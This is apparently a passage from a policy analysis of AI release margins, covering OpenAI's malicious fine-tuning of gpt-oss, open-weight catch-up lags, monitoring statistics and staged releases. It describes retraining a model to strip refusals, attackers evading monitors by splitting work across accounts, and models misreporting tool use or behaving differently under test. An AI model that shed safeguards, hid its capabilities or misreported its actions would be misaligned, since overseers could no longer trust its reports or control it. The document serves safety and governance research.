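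Suppose the threshold is again 8-hour tasks, and the best users can at first elicit the same task length as the testers, but that length grows by 5% a month. After two years it would be about 3.2 times as long. To stay below the threshold for that long, an open-weight model would have to score no higher than 2.5 hours in testing. If retraining adds another 30% that the testers did not measure, the limit falls to 1.9 hours. A developer confident in its monitoring might release a hosted model that scored 5 hours and plan to restrict access if outsiders reached 7.

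Tse and colleagues, of the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, reach the same conclusion without giving a figure. They argue that an open-weight model should be treated as crossing a threshold at a lower measured capability than a hosted one. They also say testers should measure what a well-resourced group could get the model to do by retraining it, rather than how it behaves as released. Z.AI's involvement matters because the company publishes open-weight models, and this advice would make some of its own releases harder to justify.

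The threshold can also move in the developer's favour. A given capability may become less dangerous if companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders, or if software makers repair flaws faster. Tse and colleagues therefore include society's ability to withstand harm when they set the threshold. But a developer that counts on such improvements is making another forecast, and cannot reverse the release if the improvements arrive late.

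A developer can build some protection into an open-weight model before release by removing hazardous material from the training data. The model may then never acquire the knowledge, leaving users no hidden ability to restore. Tse and colleagues consider this one of the most durable defences available, but it does not help if a user supplies the missing information through web search. Casper and colleagues add that the method has worked well for some biological knowledge, while the version OpenAI used for gpt-oss seems to have had little effect. Hacking knowledge is harder to filter out because it overlaps so much with ordinary security work.

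### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI tried to measure part of the elicitation gap before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Earlier developers had usually reported how often an open-weight model refused dangerous requests. Wallace and colleagues considered this inadequate because attackers can change the model after downloading it, so they retrained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, a method they call malicious fine-tuning.

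They imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could collect specialist data but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusals to nearly zero without making it less capable. Then they trained it in each dangerous field.

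For biology, researchers trained gpt-oss to search the web as it reasoned, using biological questions from public and internal collections. In early experiments, it was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they had o3 insert errors into real protocols and trained gpt-oss to spot them. For hacking, they gave gpt-oss a computer terminal and a browser and trained it on 264 exercises from security competitions. They kept the professional-level exercises for the final test.

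| Field | Result after retraining | Comparison with o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers on biological threats | Above the expert baseline; the released model scored zero because it refused | Lower |
| Knowledge that experts rarely write down | Strong | One point higher |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Below the expert baseline | Lower |
| Professional hacking exercises | Slight gain, within the margin of error | Lower |
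| Simulated attacks on five small networks | No successes without hints | Also no successes |

The comparison with o3 mattered because OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its High threshold in both fields. In separate tests with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, the retrained gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 on average. It scored 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model already available.

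Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding web search. Neither helped much with hacking, because the original model never refused the hacking exercises and web searches rarely turned up anything useful. It failed those exercises mostly because it planned poorly and managed its time badly. Further training, more computation at each step and other methods added no more than four percentage points.

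Repeated attempts could matter more. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries per exercise to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone searching a copy of a program for flaws could make that many attempts, but an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

The study is a much better basis for an open-weight release than a refusal rate, because its measured capability M includes some of what users will do later. It gives less assurance about what else they might do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was small, their tools were simple, and someone could restore biological knowledge through more extensive training. In some of the early training, OpenAI had used only about half as much biological material as it had for a similar hosted model. The two models still performed about equally well in biology, which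 may mean that restoring the material would add little.

Tools are the more serious omission, since they keep improving after the release. Riegler and colleagues report that AgentFlow, the system that searches automatically for better harnesses, later used an open-weight model to find ten previously unknown flaws in a widely used web browser. The search ran for a week on 192 processors, and the browser's maker confirmed all ten flaws. The model was not gpt-oss, but the result shows what a new harness can do with a model whose weights are already public.

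METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's method before the release and made 17 recommendations, all of which had to be feasible for OpenAI within 14 business days. OpenAI said it adopted nine. METR considers five of its six most urgent recommendations implemented. The sixth was to state clearly which results would put a model above the High threshold. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance, at least for biology and chemistry, but did not disclose them. Outsiders can therefore see M for the retrained model but not T, so they cannot calculate the margin.

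METR also notes that the study left out attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. Its example is a biology company that retrains the model extensively for legitimate work and then publishes the improved weights. An attacker with little money could download them. When a release is irreversible, a threat model based on one attacker's budget leaves out the work that other people may later do and give away.

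Tse and colleagues call testing under malicious fine-tuning a necessary step before an open-weight release. However, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that it remains unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

### How long a withdrawal matters

Withdrawing a hosted model does less to stop attackers once they can download an equally capable model. Casper and colleagues cite older estimates that open-weight models trail the best hosted ones by 6 to 12 months. More recently, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the lag at about four months, and the UK AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months on cyber tasks.

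Let C be the time from the release of a hosted model until users first push it past the threshold, and K the time from that release until an equally capable open-weight model appears. Techniques that work on the hosted model will probably work on the open one too. If nobody intervenes, the release gives attackers K − C of dangerous access that they would not otherwise have had. If L is the total lag between users first passing the threshold and the developer withdrawing the model, withdrawal cuts this period to L, provided L is shorter than K − C.

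In the running example, users who start level with the testers and improve by 5% a month take more than nine months to reach the threshold. An open-weight model has caught up by then, whether it lags by four months or seven, so withdrawal would come too late to prevent much. If the best users are instead 20% ahead at release and improve by 10% a month, they reach the threshold after about three months. The table shows how long attackers then have extra access if the developer takes 10 days, or the 54 days that OpenAI needed to recognise the danger in its own agents' behaviour.

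| Open-weight model catches up after | Extra access without withdrawal | With a 10-day lag | With a 54-day lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 30 days | 10 days | 30 days |
| 7 months | 120 days | 10 days | 54 days |

Withdrawal therefore matters most when a margin fails soon after release, as a thin one is likely to. But with a four-month lag between hosted and open-weight models, the developer in this example has only a month when its response can make a difference.

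These lags are averages over many tasks, and an open-weight model may take longer to catch up on the particular skill an attacker needs. It may also catch up sooner if its developer trains it on the hosted model's answers, because releasing the hosted model then brings K forward. A developer that uses the lag to predict the effect of its own release should allow for that.

### The reply from marginal risk

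Defenders of a thin margin can cite the short lag in support of their case. If a comparable open-weight model already exists, withdrawing the new model prevents little harm, but releasing it also added little. K in the formula is then close to zero, so there is almost no period of extra danger. On this view, a release should be judged by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what attackers can already do.

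This reasoning about marginal risk is sound for a single release and follows from the definition of a capability threshold. Anthropic used a version of it in June 2026. Kimi K2.7 belongs to a series of open-weight models, so if it could find the same flaws as Fable 5, shutting down Fable 5 did not eliminate the ability described in Amazon's report. OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight for gpt-oss than for its earlier releases because it would have few useful ways to intervene after release.

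The comparison has to be with an alternative that attackers can use. Most of the models in Anthropic's test were hosted, with their own safeguards and monitoring, so an attacker who switches to one may still get caught. Testers should also compare more than benchmark scores, since one of two models with similar scores may be easier to retrain or make fewer mistakes over a long project. They should put the same effort into both models. Wallace and colleagues retrained gpt-oss but not the open-weight models they compared it with, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do and overestimated how much gpt-oss would add.

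A developer can't rely on both low marginal risk and monitoring to justify the same release. If open-weight models already offer the same capability, the release may be acceptable, but being able to withdraw the model adds almost nothing to the case for it. If withdrawal would prevent serious harm, the release must have added a serious risk, and the developer needs either an adequate testing margin or good reason to think it would act in time.

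The argument is least reliable over a series of releases. Suppose the best open-weight model can complete 5-hour tasks, and each new release increases that length by 5%. Every developer can truthfully say that its model adds little to what is already available. But after ten such releases, none of which can be undone, the best open-weight model can complete 8.1-hour tasks, which is past the threshold.

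Wallace and colleagues warn of this in their study and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well. An open-weight developer following this advice would keep a margin below a fixed threshold even when a rival has already released a model almost as capable.

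## What a period without incidents shows

Most releases pass without any known catastrophe, and a developer may cite months without one as evidence that its margin was wide enough. That evidence is very weak if hardly anyone seriously tried to misuse the model, or if the developer was unlikely to notice a successful attempt.

### What a developer can watch

Measure 3.5 of the EU's Code of Practice gives examples of monitoring methods. They include leaderboards, bug bounties, usage logs, searches of public sites, user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, forms for reporting serious incidents, regular talks with the people affected, and support for independent research. Developers can also record breaches of their usage rules and study things outsiders cannot see, such as the hidden reasoning of a hosted model. Signatories must consider these examples but need not adopt them all.

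The measure's requirements on outside evaluators are firmer. Signatories must give an adequate number of them free access to the most capable version on the market, to its reasoning where available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. If the evaluators follow the developer's disclosure procedure, the developer can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days. These access duties do not apply to a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" for the risk in question.

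Some of these methods measure capability and others measure misuse. A leaderboard entry, a bug bounty report or an evaluator's test can show what outsiders can get a model to do before anyone uses it to do harm. In the running example, where testers measured 5-hour tasks and the threshold is 8 hours, a public demonstration at 6.5 hours would be a leading indicator, meaning one that changes before the harm. A closed account, a piece of malware or an incident report is usually a lagging indicator, because someone has already begun to misuse the model. Such evidence can still appear before the harm if the attacker fails at first or needs a long time to prepare.

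A capability indicator also lets the developer estimate the elicitation gap, G(t), when there have been no incidents. If 40 outside teams have tried to extend the model's task length and the best has reached 5.5 hours, the developer can estimate that the gap is about 10%. A count of zero misuse incidents doesn't allow such an estimate, because the count could be zero whether the gap is 10% or 50%.

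People mostly publish results that earn them credit. Many outsiders compete on coding benchmarks, but few report how well a model plans work with a pathogen. An attacker who finds a better method has strong reasons to keep it secret. In the most dangerous fields, the developer therefore has to rely largely on evaluators it has given access to.

### How many attempts the quiet covers

The statistical bound that applied to testers also applies to users. If n people independently try to get dangerous help from a model and all of them fail, the rule of three lets the developer be 95% confident that the chance of success per attempt, p, is below about 3/n. The rule holds because the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3.

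The rule holds only if the developer would notice every success. If the developer would notice only a share s of them, the chance of noticing none is (1 − sp)ⁿ, and the upper bound on p rises to about 3/(ns). With 1,000 attempts and s = 0.3, the bound is 1% instead of 0.3%. At a success rate of 1%, about ten attempts would succeed and the developer would notice three on average, but there would still be a 5% chance of noticing none.

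Here n is the number of serious attempts by people able to exploit the help, and most conversations with a model are not such attempts. Suppose a model has handled a hundred million conversations, of which 50 were such attempts to get help with a weapon. With s = 0.3, the bound is 3/15, or 20%. The other conversations don't affect the bound, because they don't count towards n. The developer also can't find n by counting the suspicious conversations in its logs, because n includes attempts the developer failed to recognise.

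Attackers often copy each other, which makes their attempts less informative. If 1,000 attempts all used the same ten methods, the developer has learned about ten methods. Even if it would have noticed every success, the 95% bound on the chance that another method works is about 26%. (The approximation 3/n gives 30%, which is slightly too high for so few trials.)

A developer can estimate s by asking staff to pose as attackers and recording how many its monitors catch. If the monitors catch 6 of 20, the best estimate is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 54%. If s is 12%, the bound for 1,000 attempts is 2.5% instead of 1%. Staff can only act out attacks they have thought of, so the exercise probably overestimates s for other attacks.

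### From quiet months to a probability

The rule of three gives an upper limit on a success rate. To estimate the probability that users have pushed the model past the threshold, a developer also needs a starting estimate (a prior), which it can base on its pre-release tests.

Let π be this prior and q the probability that a crossing would have shown itself during the period. Assume also that there are no false alarms. After a quiet period, Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a crossing as

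π(1 − q) / [π(1 − q) + (1 − π)].

Suppose a developer initially estimates a 10% chance that its model has crossed a capability threshold, then sees no incidents for three months. If monitoring had a 50% chance of detecting a crossing in that time, the estimate falls to 5.3%. If the chance was only 5%, the estimate falls to 9.5%, and the developer has learned almost nothing from the three months without incidents.

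Monitoring doesn't have to be unusually poor for q to be as low as 0.05. For example, q is 0.05 if there is a 40% chance that a capable attacker tries and succeeds within the three months, a 25% chance that the success leaves a trace in the developer's records, and a 50% chance that someone recognises the trace. Detection lag also lowers q, because a sign that reaches the developer in the fourth month doesn't count towards it. Fraud should have a much higher q than biological weapons, because it has many attackers and its victims complain.

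To lower the estimate from 10% to 1%, q has to be about 0.91 over the whole period. If each quarter brought an independent chance of detection, reaching that value would take less than a year at 50% a quarter and nearly twelve years at 5%.

Meanwhile the gap may grow. Suppose a quiet quarter has lowered the developer's estimate of the probability that the model is past the threshold to 5.3%, but better tools give a model still below the threshold a 5% chance of passing it in the next quarter. By the end of that quarter the probability is back at 10%, before the developer accounts for any new observations. A developer should therefore be careful about using a quiet first quarter to justify less monitoring in the second.

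### What engineers learned from software that had not failed

Engineers faced a similar problem with software for aircraft and nuclear reactors. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, cite a common requirement that civil airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years.

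They asked what someone can conclude after software has run for t₀ hours without failing. For an observer with no prior knowledge of the failure rate, the probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After software has run for 1,000 hours without failure, there is an even chance that it will do so for another 1,000, and about a 9% chance that it will for another 10,000. To have an even chance of a billion hours, the observer would first need to see a billion hours without failure, or else have strong confidence from some other source. In one example, someone who can test for only 1,000 hours but wants an even chance of a million must more or less believe before testing that the software will last that long.

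In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also published in 1993, Butler and Finelli calculated the expected wait to see one failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. The wait is more than a million years with a single copy on test, and still 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

A popular AI model has far more than 10,000 users at once, so its developer collects experience much faster than an aircraft maker. That experience is good evidence about faults that any user might trigger, such as invented sources. It is much weaker evidence about misuse, because only serious attempts count, and there may be very few of those even when a model has hundreds of millions of users.

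Butler and Finelli describe an exception that is more favourable to testing before release. If a system rarely receives an input but engineers can test each input quickly, they can gather enough evidence in a feasible time. Under Butler and Finelli's assumptions, testing takes 1.14 million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second and 16 days for one that receives an input once a month. Serious attempts at misuse are also rare inputs, and testers can make more of them in a few weeks than the developer might otherwise see in years. However, Butler and Finelli add that testers must check whether each output is correct, which often takes much longer than producing it. A full check of a laboratory protocol could take months.

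#### Fixing faults as they appear

A developer that closes each dangerous route as users reveal it will probably see fewer incidents over time. Littlewood and Strigini explain that such progress slows down because faults that occur often tend to show up first, so engineers remove those early and wait longer and longer for the rest. In their data from a command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose 3.6-fold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while total testing time rose almost 12-fold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

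A period without incidents after a series of fixes may mean only that the developer has dealt with the common routes to misuse. Dealing with those is most of what matters for fraud, but it is less reassuring when a single success by a rare route could cause a catastrophe.

#### A good record with earlier models

Littlewood and Strigini also considered how far a record of good products supports trust in the next one. An observer who began with no knowledge of how well a method works, and has seen it succeed n times out of n, should give it an (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of succeeding again. For a developer whose last five models all stayed below the threshold, that chance is 6/7, which leaves a 14% chance that the sixth will not. Even this is probably optimistic, because the formula applies only if the new product resembles the old ones, and nobody has a convincing measure of similarity between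 complex software systems.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that their earlier work had not set a fixed numerical limit on what anyone could demonstrate. Faster computers had made much longer testing feasible, which shifted some of the doubt to the test equipment and the method for deciding whether an output was correct. They also described setting a less strict requirement at the start of a system's working life, and openly treating this as a decision about acceptable risk, as an alternative to overstating the evidence. A developer that releases a model with a thin margin could likewise state the risk it is accepting, instead of treating a period without incidents as proof that the risk is low.

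### How much a good prior adds

Developers usually know more than the observer in these formulas. Conservative Bayesian inference lets an assessor use a limited belief, such as 80% confidence that the system cannot fail catastrophically. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, explains that the method considers every complete prior that fits this belief and uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion.

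The reason for such caution is that a system without catastrophes produces only favorable data. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) argues that any detailed assumption about the failure rate is questionable when the data contain few or no failures.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive worst-case probabilities that software will keep running without failure. A simplified calculation of this kind can be applied to a model's margin. Suppose the developer has confidence θ, based on its tests, that no attempt to get dangerous help can succeed. If it is wrong, each attempt succeeds with an unknown probability p. After 1,000 independent attempts with no success, and monitoring that would have revealed any, the probability that the next 1,000 also fail is

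[θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)²⁰⁰⁰] / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰].

The conservative answer uses the value of p that makes this smallest. The table gives that answer for three levels of prior confidence and for monitoring that would reveal only 30% of successes.

| Prior confidence that no attempt can succeed | Before any attempts | After 1,000 quiet attempts, every success visible | After 1,000 quiet attempts, 30% of successes visible |
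|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 89% |
| 50% | 50% | 83% | 69% |
| 20% | 20% | 62% | 40% |

Quiet operation raises the probability in every row, so a developer is right to count it as evidence. But with monitoring that reveals 30% of successes, a thousand quiet attempts raise a prior of 50% only to 69%, still below the better-tested model's prior. A developer with weak tests would need much better monitoring or many more quiet attempts to make up the difference.

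The conclusion also becomes weaker the further ahead the developer looks. With a prior of 80% and every success visible, the worst-case chance that the next 1,000 attempts all fail is 94%, but for the next 10,000 it is 85%. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a method that Bishop and colleagues use for autonomous vehicles, which gives a lower bound on the chance of running without failure over a set future period. The bound rises as safe operation accumulates. For an AI model, this would support a claim about the next few months of similar use, but not about a much longer period, in which users may have new tools.

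All these figures assume independent attempts. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) drops that assumption and finds that, under some prior beliefs, additional runs without failure eventually reduce a conservative assessor's confidence. A very long series without failure can also be a sign that the runs were too similar. If a thousand customers all ask for similar help with programming and get harmless answers, the developer learns little about how the model would respond to someone who asks for something different.

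### Use that the developer does not see

The share s depends first on whether the developer keeps any record of the attempt. Some customers, including the service behind the virology platform that Anthropic discovered, have agreements under which the developer retains no data. Other companies may run the model for customers in their own clouds, where the developer sees much less. The developer of an open-weight model has no usage records from private copies. Attackers can also split a job across models or accounts, so that the developer can't tell from any single record what they are doing.

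A developer can monitor a much larger share of its traffic than of attacks, because attackers can choose where to work. Suppose it keeps records of 80% of all traffic, but 80% of serious attempts occur in the other 20%. If its staff would recognise half of the successful attempts in the records, then s is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. For 1,000 attempts without a known success, the bound is then 3%. A developer that wrongly assumed attempts were spread evenly across traffic would calculate a bound of 0.75%.

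Records can also disappear before anyone knows they matter. Signatories to the EU's Code acknowledge that information leading up to a serious incident is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten by the time they learn of the incident, and they accept this as a reason to collect it in advance. For example, a developer that deletes most logs after 30 days cannot check whether a technique discovered in the sixth month was already in use in the second.

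Even complete records may lack the necessary detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider software in an autonomous car that decides whether to allow a planned manoeuvre or to intervene. The software can fail by intervening when there is no danger or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre. If the log records failures but not their type, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when trying to use the data conservatively.

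When a filter blocks a request for help with a toxin, the log records the request but not whether the model could have given a useful answer. Salako and Muhammad point out a similar problem with cars. When a car brakes and no crash follows, the safe outcome doesn't necessarily show that braking was needed, so engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without it. An AI developer could similarly run the blocked request on an isolated copy of the model without the filter and ask an expert to judge the answer. Without that test, a record of successful blocking is evidence about the filter but gives little information about the margin.

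### When tests and monitors miss the same thing

Tests and monitoring look like separate lines of defence. If each misses 10% of the routes to a dangerous capability, and their mistakes are independent, together they will miss only 1%. A developer might then argue that good monitoring lets it accept less certainty from its tests.

Mistakes in testing and monitoring are probably not independent, because a developer often uses the same threat model for both. If its experts believe attackers will need help growing a virus, they write test questions about that step and train monitors to recognise similar requests. If an attacker needs help with a different step, the tests may not have covered it and the monitors may not recognise the request.

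Using separate teams and methods reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the engineering practice of having different teams write versions of the same program, in the hope that their errors will differ. Experiments found that this improved reliability by much less than it would have if the versions failed independently. One reason was that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too.

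The same effect could be large for AI models. Suppose that 90% of dangerous routes are easy to foresee, and tests and monitors each miss 2% of those. The other 10% are hard to foresee, and tests and monitors each miss 82% of them. Each then misses 10% of all routes, as before. But even if their mistakes are independent within each group, both miss 6.8% of all routes, instead of the 1% expected if their mistakes were independent across all routes.

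A blind spot also limits what the developer can learn by waiting. In the earlier example, the prior probability of a crossing was 10%. If there is a 50% chance that a crossing would happen by a route the monitors cannot detect, the estimate never falls below 5.3%, however many years pass without an incident. The developer can lower it further only by looking for different things, for example by letting outside evaluators choose their own threat models or by searching the logs for behaviour that fits none of the developer's existing categories.

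### Simulating a deployment before release

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (16 June 2026) describes a way to get, before a model is released, some of the evidence that ordinary use would provide. The method, called Deployment Simulation, takes real conversations with an earlier model, removes that model's last answer and has the new model write a replacement. Another model grades the new answers for known kinds of misbehaviour, and an automated audit looks for new kinds. After the release, OpenAI can apply the same measurements to real conversations to check how accurately the simulation predicted the model's behaviour.

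In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about tool use or producing disallowed sexual content. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so if a problem occurred 10 times in 100,000 answers, a typical forecast would have been 15 or about 7.

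The simulation was best at predicting large changes. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 84% of cases. It can be compared with OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, only for some kinds of disallowed content. For those, the simulation was right in 92% of cases and the existing tests in 54%.

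The results for GPT-5.4 were less impressive. OpenAI registered forecasts before the release. It revised them afterwards because it had improved the simulation, but nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes yet. Overall, the revised forecasts were no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. For one behaviour, in which the model uses a browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, the real rate was 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which they expect to be able to reduce.

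Models have trouble telling the simulation from real use. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and nearly all traditional tests. This makes it harder for a model to behave well only when it recognises a test, although it doesn't rule out other forms of concealment.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), OpenAI researchers repeat the simulation with about 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024. A version of the rule of three applies here too, so a behaviour that occurs in 0.003% of answers has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of this size. The public data gave useful forecasts for ordinary chat, which suggests that outsiders could run such checks without access to private logs. However, for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with using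 tools and completing long tasks, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. Using tools and completing long tasks are also the abilities that matter most for many hacking threats.

#### Why ordinary behaviour is easier to predict than the worst case

OpenAI does not expect the simulation to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, so a service that handles a billion messages could have nearly 5,000 instances of a behaviour that the simulation doesn't reliably measure. A sample of one million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in ten million. OpenAI therefore describes the method as an addition to adversarial testing, not a replacement for it.

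A larger sample would help with rare behaviour but would not solve the problem for an elicitation margin, which has to cover what the most capable users can get from the model. The simulation samples what typical users ask for. Williams and colleagues' forecasts of ChatGPT use excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from OpenAI's coding tool and from developers who connect their own software to the models. A separate experiment covered the coding tool, but only its use by OpenAI employees. OpenAI may monitor customers' use in other ways, but the forecasts leave out many of the settings in which a skilled user would build better tools around a model.

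The conversations also come from people who were using the previous model. If an attacker gave up because that model failed at the second step, there is no third step to replay. The simulation replaces a single answer, whereas someone trying to get the most out of the new model will react to its answers, correct its mistakes and try again, perhaps for weeks. Simulating several turns did not noticeably improve OpenAI's forecasts in early experiments, but OpenAI was forecasting how often ordinary misbehaviour would occur.

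The grading measures what a model does, not the most it could do. A grader can record that a model complied with a request for help with violence and still not establish whether the help was any good.

A developer could adapt the method to look for dangerous capability. It could replay conversations from accounts it closed for misuse, using a version of the new model with refusals removed, and have expert testers continue from where the attackers stopped. This would show how much more the new model could help people who have already tried to cause harm. The sample couldn't be used to estimate how often ordinary users run into trouble, and it would miss attackers the developer never noticed.

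Deployment Simulation nevertheless weakens the argument for releasing a model early to learn from its use. OpenAI can now get much of the same information about common kinds of misbehaviour from old conversations, without exposing anyone to the new model. But old conversations cannot show what skilled and persistent users will get the new model to do, which is the evidence most needed when the margin is thin.

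## Staged release with triggers fixed in advance

Monitoring can justify a thinner elicitation margin only if the developer can detect dangerous use, act before it causes harm, and still take the capability away. Even a developer that detects every attack within an hour cannot take the capability away from attackers who have already downloaded the weights. Being able to shut a model down the same day does not help against an attack that nobody notices.

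Riegler and colleagues reach a similar position by asking who should be responsible for testing. They want developers to publish test results as lower bounds and disclose how they elicited them, since outsiders with better software can get more out of a model than its developer did. Developers should keep monitoring hosted models, which they still control, but should do the elicitation for open-weight models before release because they will have no control afterwards. Riegler and colleagues also want independent evaluators to have the resources to try what the developer can't.

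This is a sensible division of labor, but Riegler and colleagues don't work out how much testing margin a developer may give up in exchange for monitoring. They also don't excuse the developer of a hosted model from testing it, since testing is the only way the developer can judge what the model can do before release.

In a staged release, the developer widens access in steps, and each step depends on what it observed during the previous one. A trigger is an observation that the developer has committed in advance to answer with a specific restriction or withdrawal. Limiting early access limits the effects of a mistake, and a trigger makes it more likely that someone corrects it.

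### Combining the three conditions

Suppose that a model turns out to be past the capability threshold after all. For this calculation, let s be the share of dangerous use that the developer detects, q the chance that its response comes before the harm, and r the share of the harm that the response still prevents. Monitoring then prevents a share sqr of the expected harm, which falls to

1 − sqr

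times what it would otherwise have been. The formula is only an illustration, and the numbers that follow are invented.

If s = 0.8, q = 0.86 and r = 0.9, monitoring prevents 62% of the expected harm and 38% remains. A q of 0.86 corresponds to an average lag of 10 days and a harm that takes 60 days on average. A developer that would have accepted a 1% chance of having misjudged the model's capability could now accept a 2.6% chance with the same expected harm.

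To convert this into margin, the developer has to know how quickly a wider margin reduces the chance of misjudgement. Suppose that the chance falls in proportion to exp(−m/k), where m is the margin and k is the extra margin that cuts the chance by a factor of about 2.7. The expected harm stays the same when the margin shrinks from m to m′ if

(1 − sqr) exp(−m′/k) = exp(−m/k),

which gives a saving of m − m′ = −k ln(1 − sqr). With the values above, this is about 0.97k.

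In the running example, testers measured 5-hour tasks, the threshold is 8 hours, and the margin is the natural logarithm of 8/5. If k = 0.2, the developer has to widen the margin by 22% to cut the chance of misjudgement by a factor of 2.7. Monitoring then raises the developer's release limit by a factor of 1.21, from 5 hours to about 6 hours. If k = 0.1, the limit rises only to 5.5 hours.

| Situation | s | q | r | Tolerable chance of misjudgement | Margin saved |
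|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 2.6 times as high | 0.97k |
| Monitors see only 30% of dangerous use | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 1.3 times as high | 0.26k |
| Attacker needs the model for only about a day | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 1.07 times as high | 0.07k |
| All three factors near 0.97 | 0.966 | 0.966 | 0.966 | 10 times as high | 2.3k |
| Open weights, which nobody can recall | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0 | Unchanged | None |

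The tolerable chance rises tenfold only if all three factors are near 0.97. Improving one of them is not enough. Even if the monitors in the first row saw all dangerous use, the tolerable chance would rise only 4.4 times.

The exponential form is also an assumption. If the tests have a blind spot, or the model hides what it can do, a wider margin may barely reduce the chance of misjudgement. The developer then can't trade monitoring for margin at a fixed rate.

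### How the factors affect each other

The formula multiplies averages, which can mislead if the attackers who are hardest to detect also work fastest and are hardest to stop. Suppose half the attackers are clumsy, with all three factors at 0.98, and half are skilled, with s = 0.62, q = 0.74 and r = 0.82. The averages are again 0.8, 0.86 and 0.9. If both groups would do equal harm, monitoring works slightly better than the formula predicts, and the tolerable chance of misjudgement rises by a factor of 2.9. But if the skilled half would do 90% of the harm, it rises by a factor of only 1.8. The developer should therefore weight its estimates by how much harm each kind of attacker could do rather than by the number of attackers.

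Improving one factor can also make another worse. A developer could raise s by waiting until suspicious accounts leave more evidence, but it would then respond later, lowering q. A developer that measures detection in one exercise and speed in another may miss this tradeoff, so it should measure q only among the cases its monitors detect.

Detection may also be worst for the models that the developer has misjudged, like the unmonitored model in the Hugging Face attack. Suppose s is normally 0.8 but falls to 0.4 for these models. The tolerable chance of misjudgement then rises by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2.6. The formula should use the lower value of s because it applies only to models that turn out to be more capable than the tests suggested.

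### Three staged releases in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected partners a preview of a Mythos model that the company did not plan to release generally. It later extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, according to Anthropic (2026). Because Anthropic knew who the partners were and could cut off their access, s and r were probably higher than they would have been in a public release.

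The preview also gave defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable model, but possibly not much. Riegler and colleagues recount that the UK AI Security Institute published an evaluation of another developer's model on 30 April, 23 days after the announcement. That model scored 71.4% on expert-level hacking tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos, and completed the Institute's 32-step simulated attack in two of ten attempts, against three for Mythos. Riegler and colleagues conclude that restricting a model still gives defenders time to fix particular flaws in particular products, but does less to contain the general capability.

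A preview for defenders is also better evidence of what a model can do than of whether monitoring works. Skilled partners who report their results can show how far the elicitation gap has grown. But they have no reason to hide their work or use stolen accounts, so a preview without incidents is weak evidence that the developer would notice someone who did either.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, first to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow within days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, while a small group of testers can use the model's full hacking abilities. OpenAI plans to widen that access and loosen the safeguards through a programme called Daybreak. These restrictions give some protection if Astra is even better at hacking than OpenAI thinks, because the company already treats that field as dangerous, but much less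 if OpenAI has underestimated Astra in a field it has not restricted.

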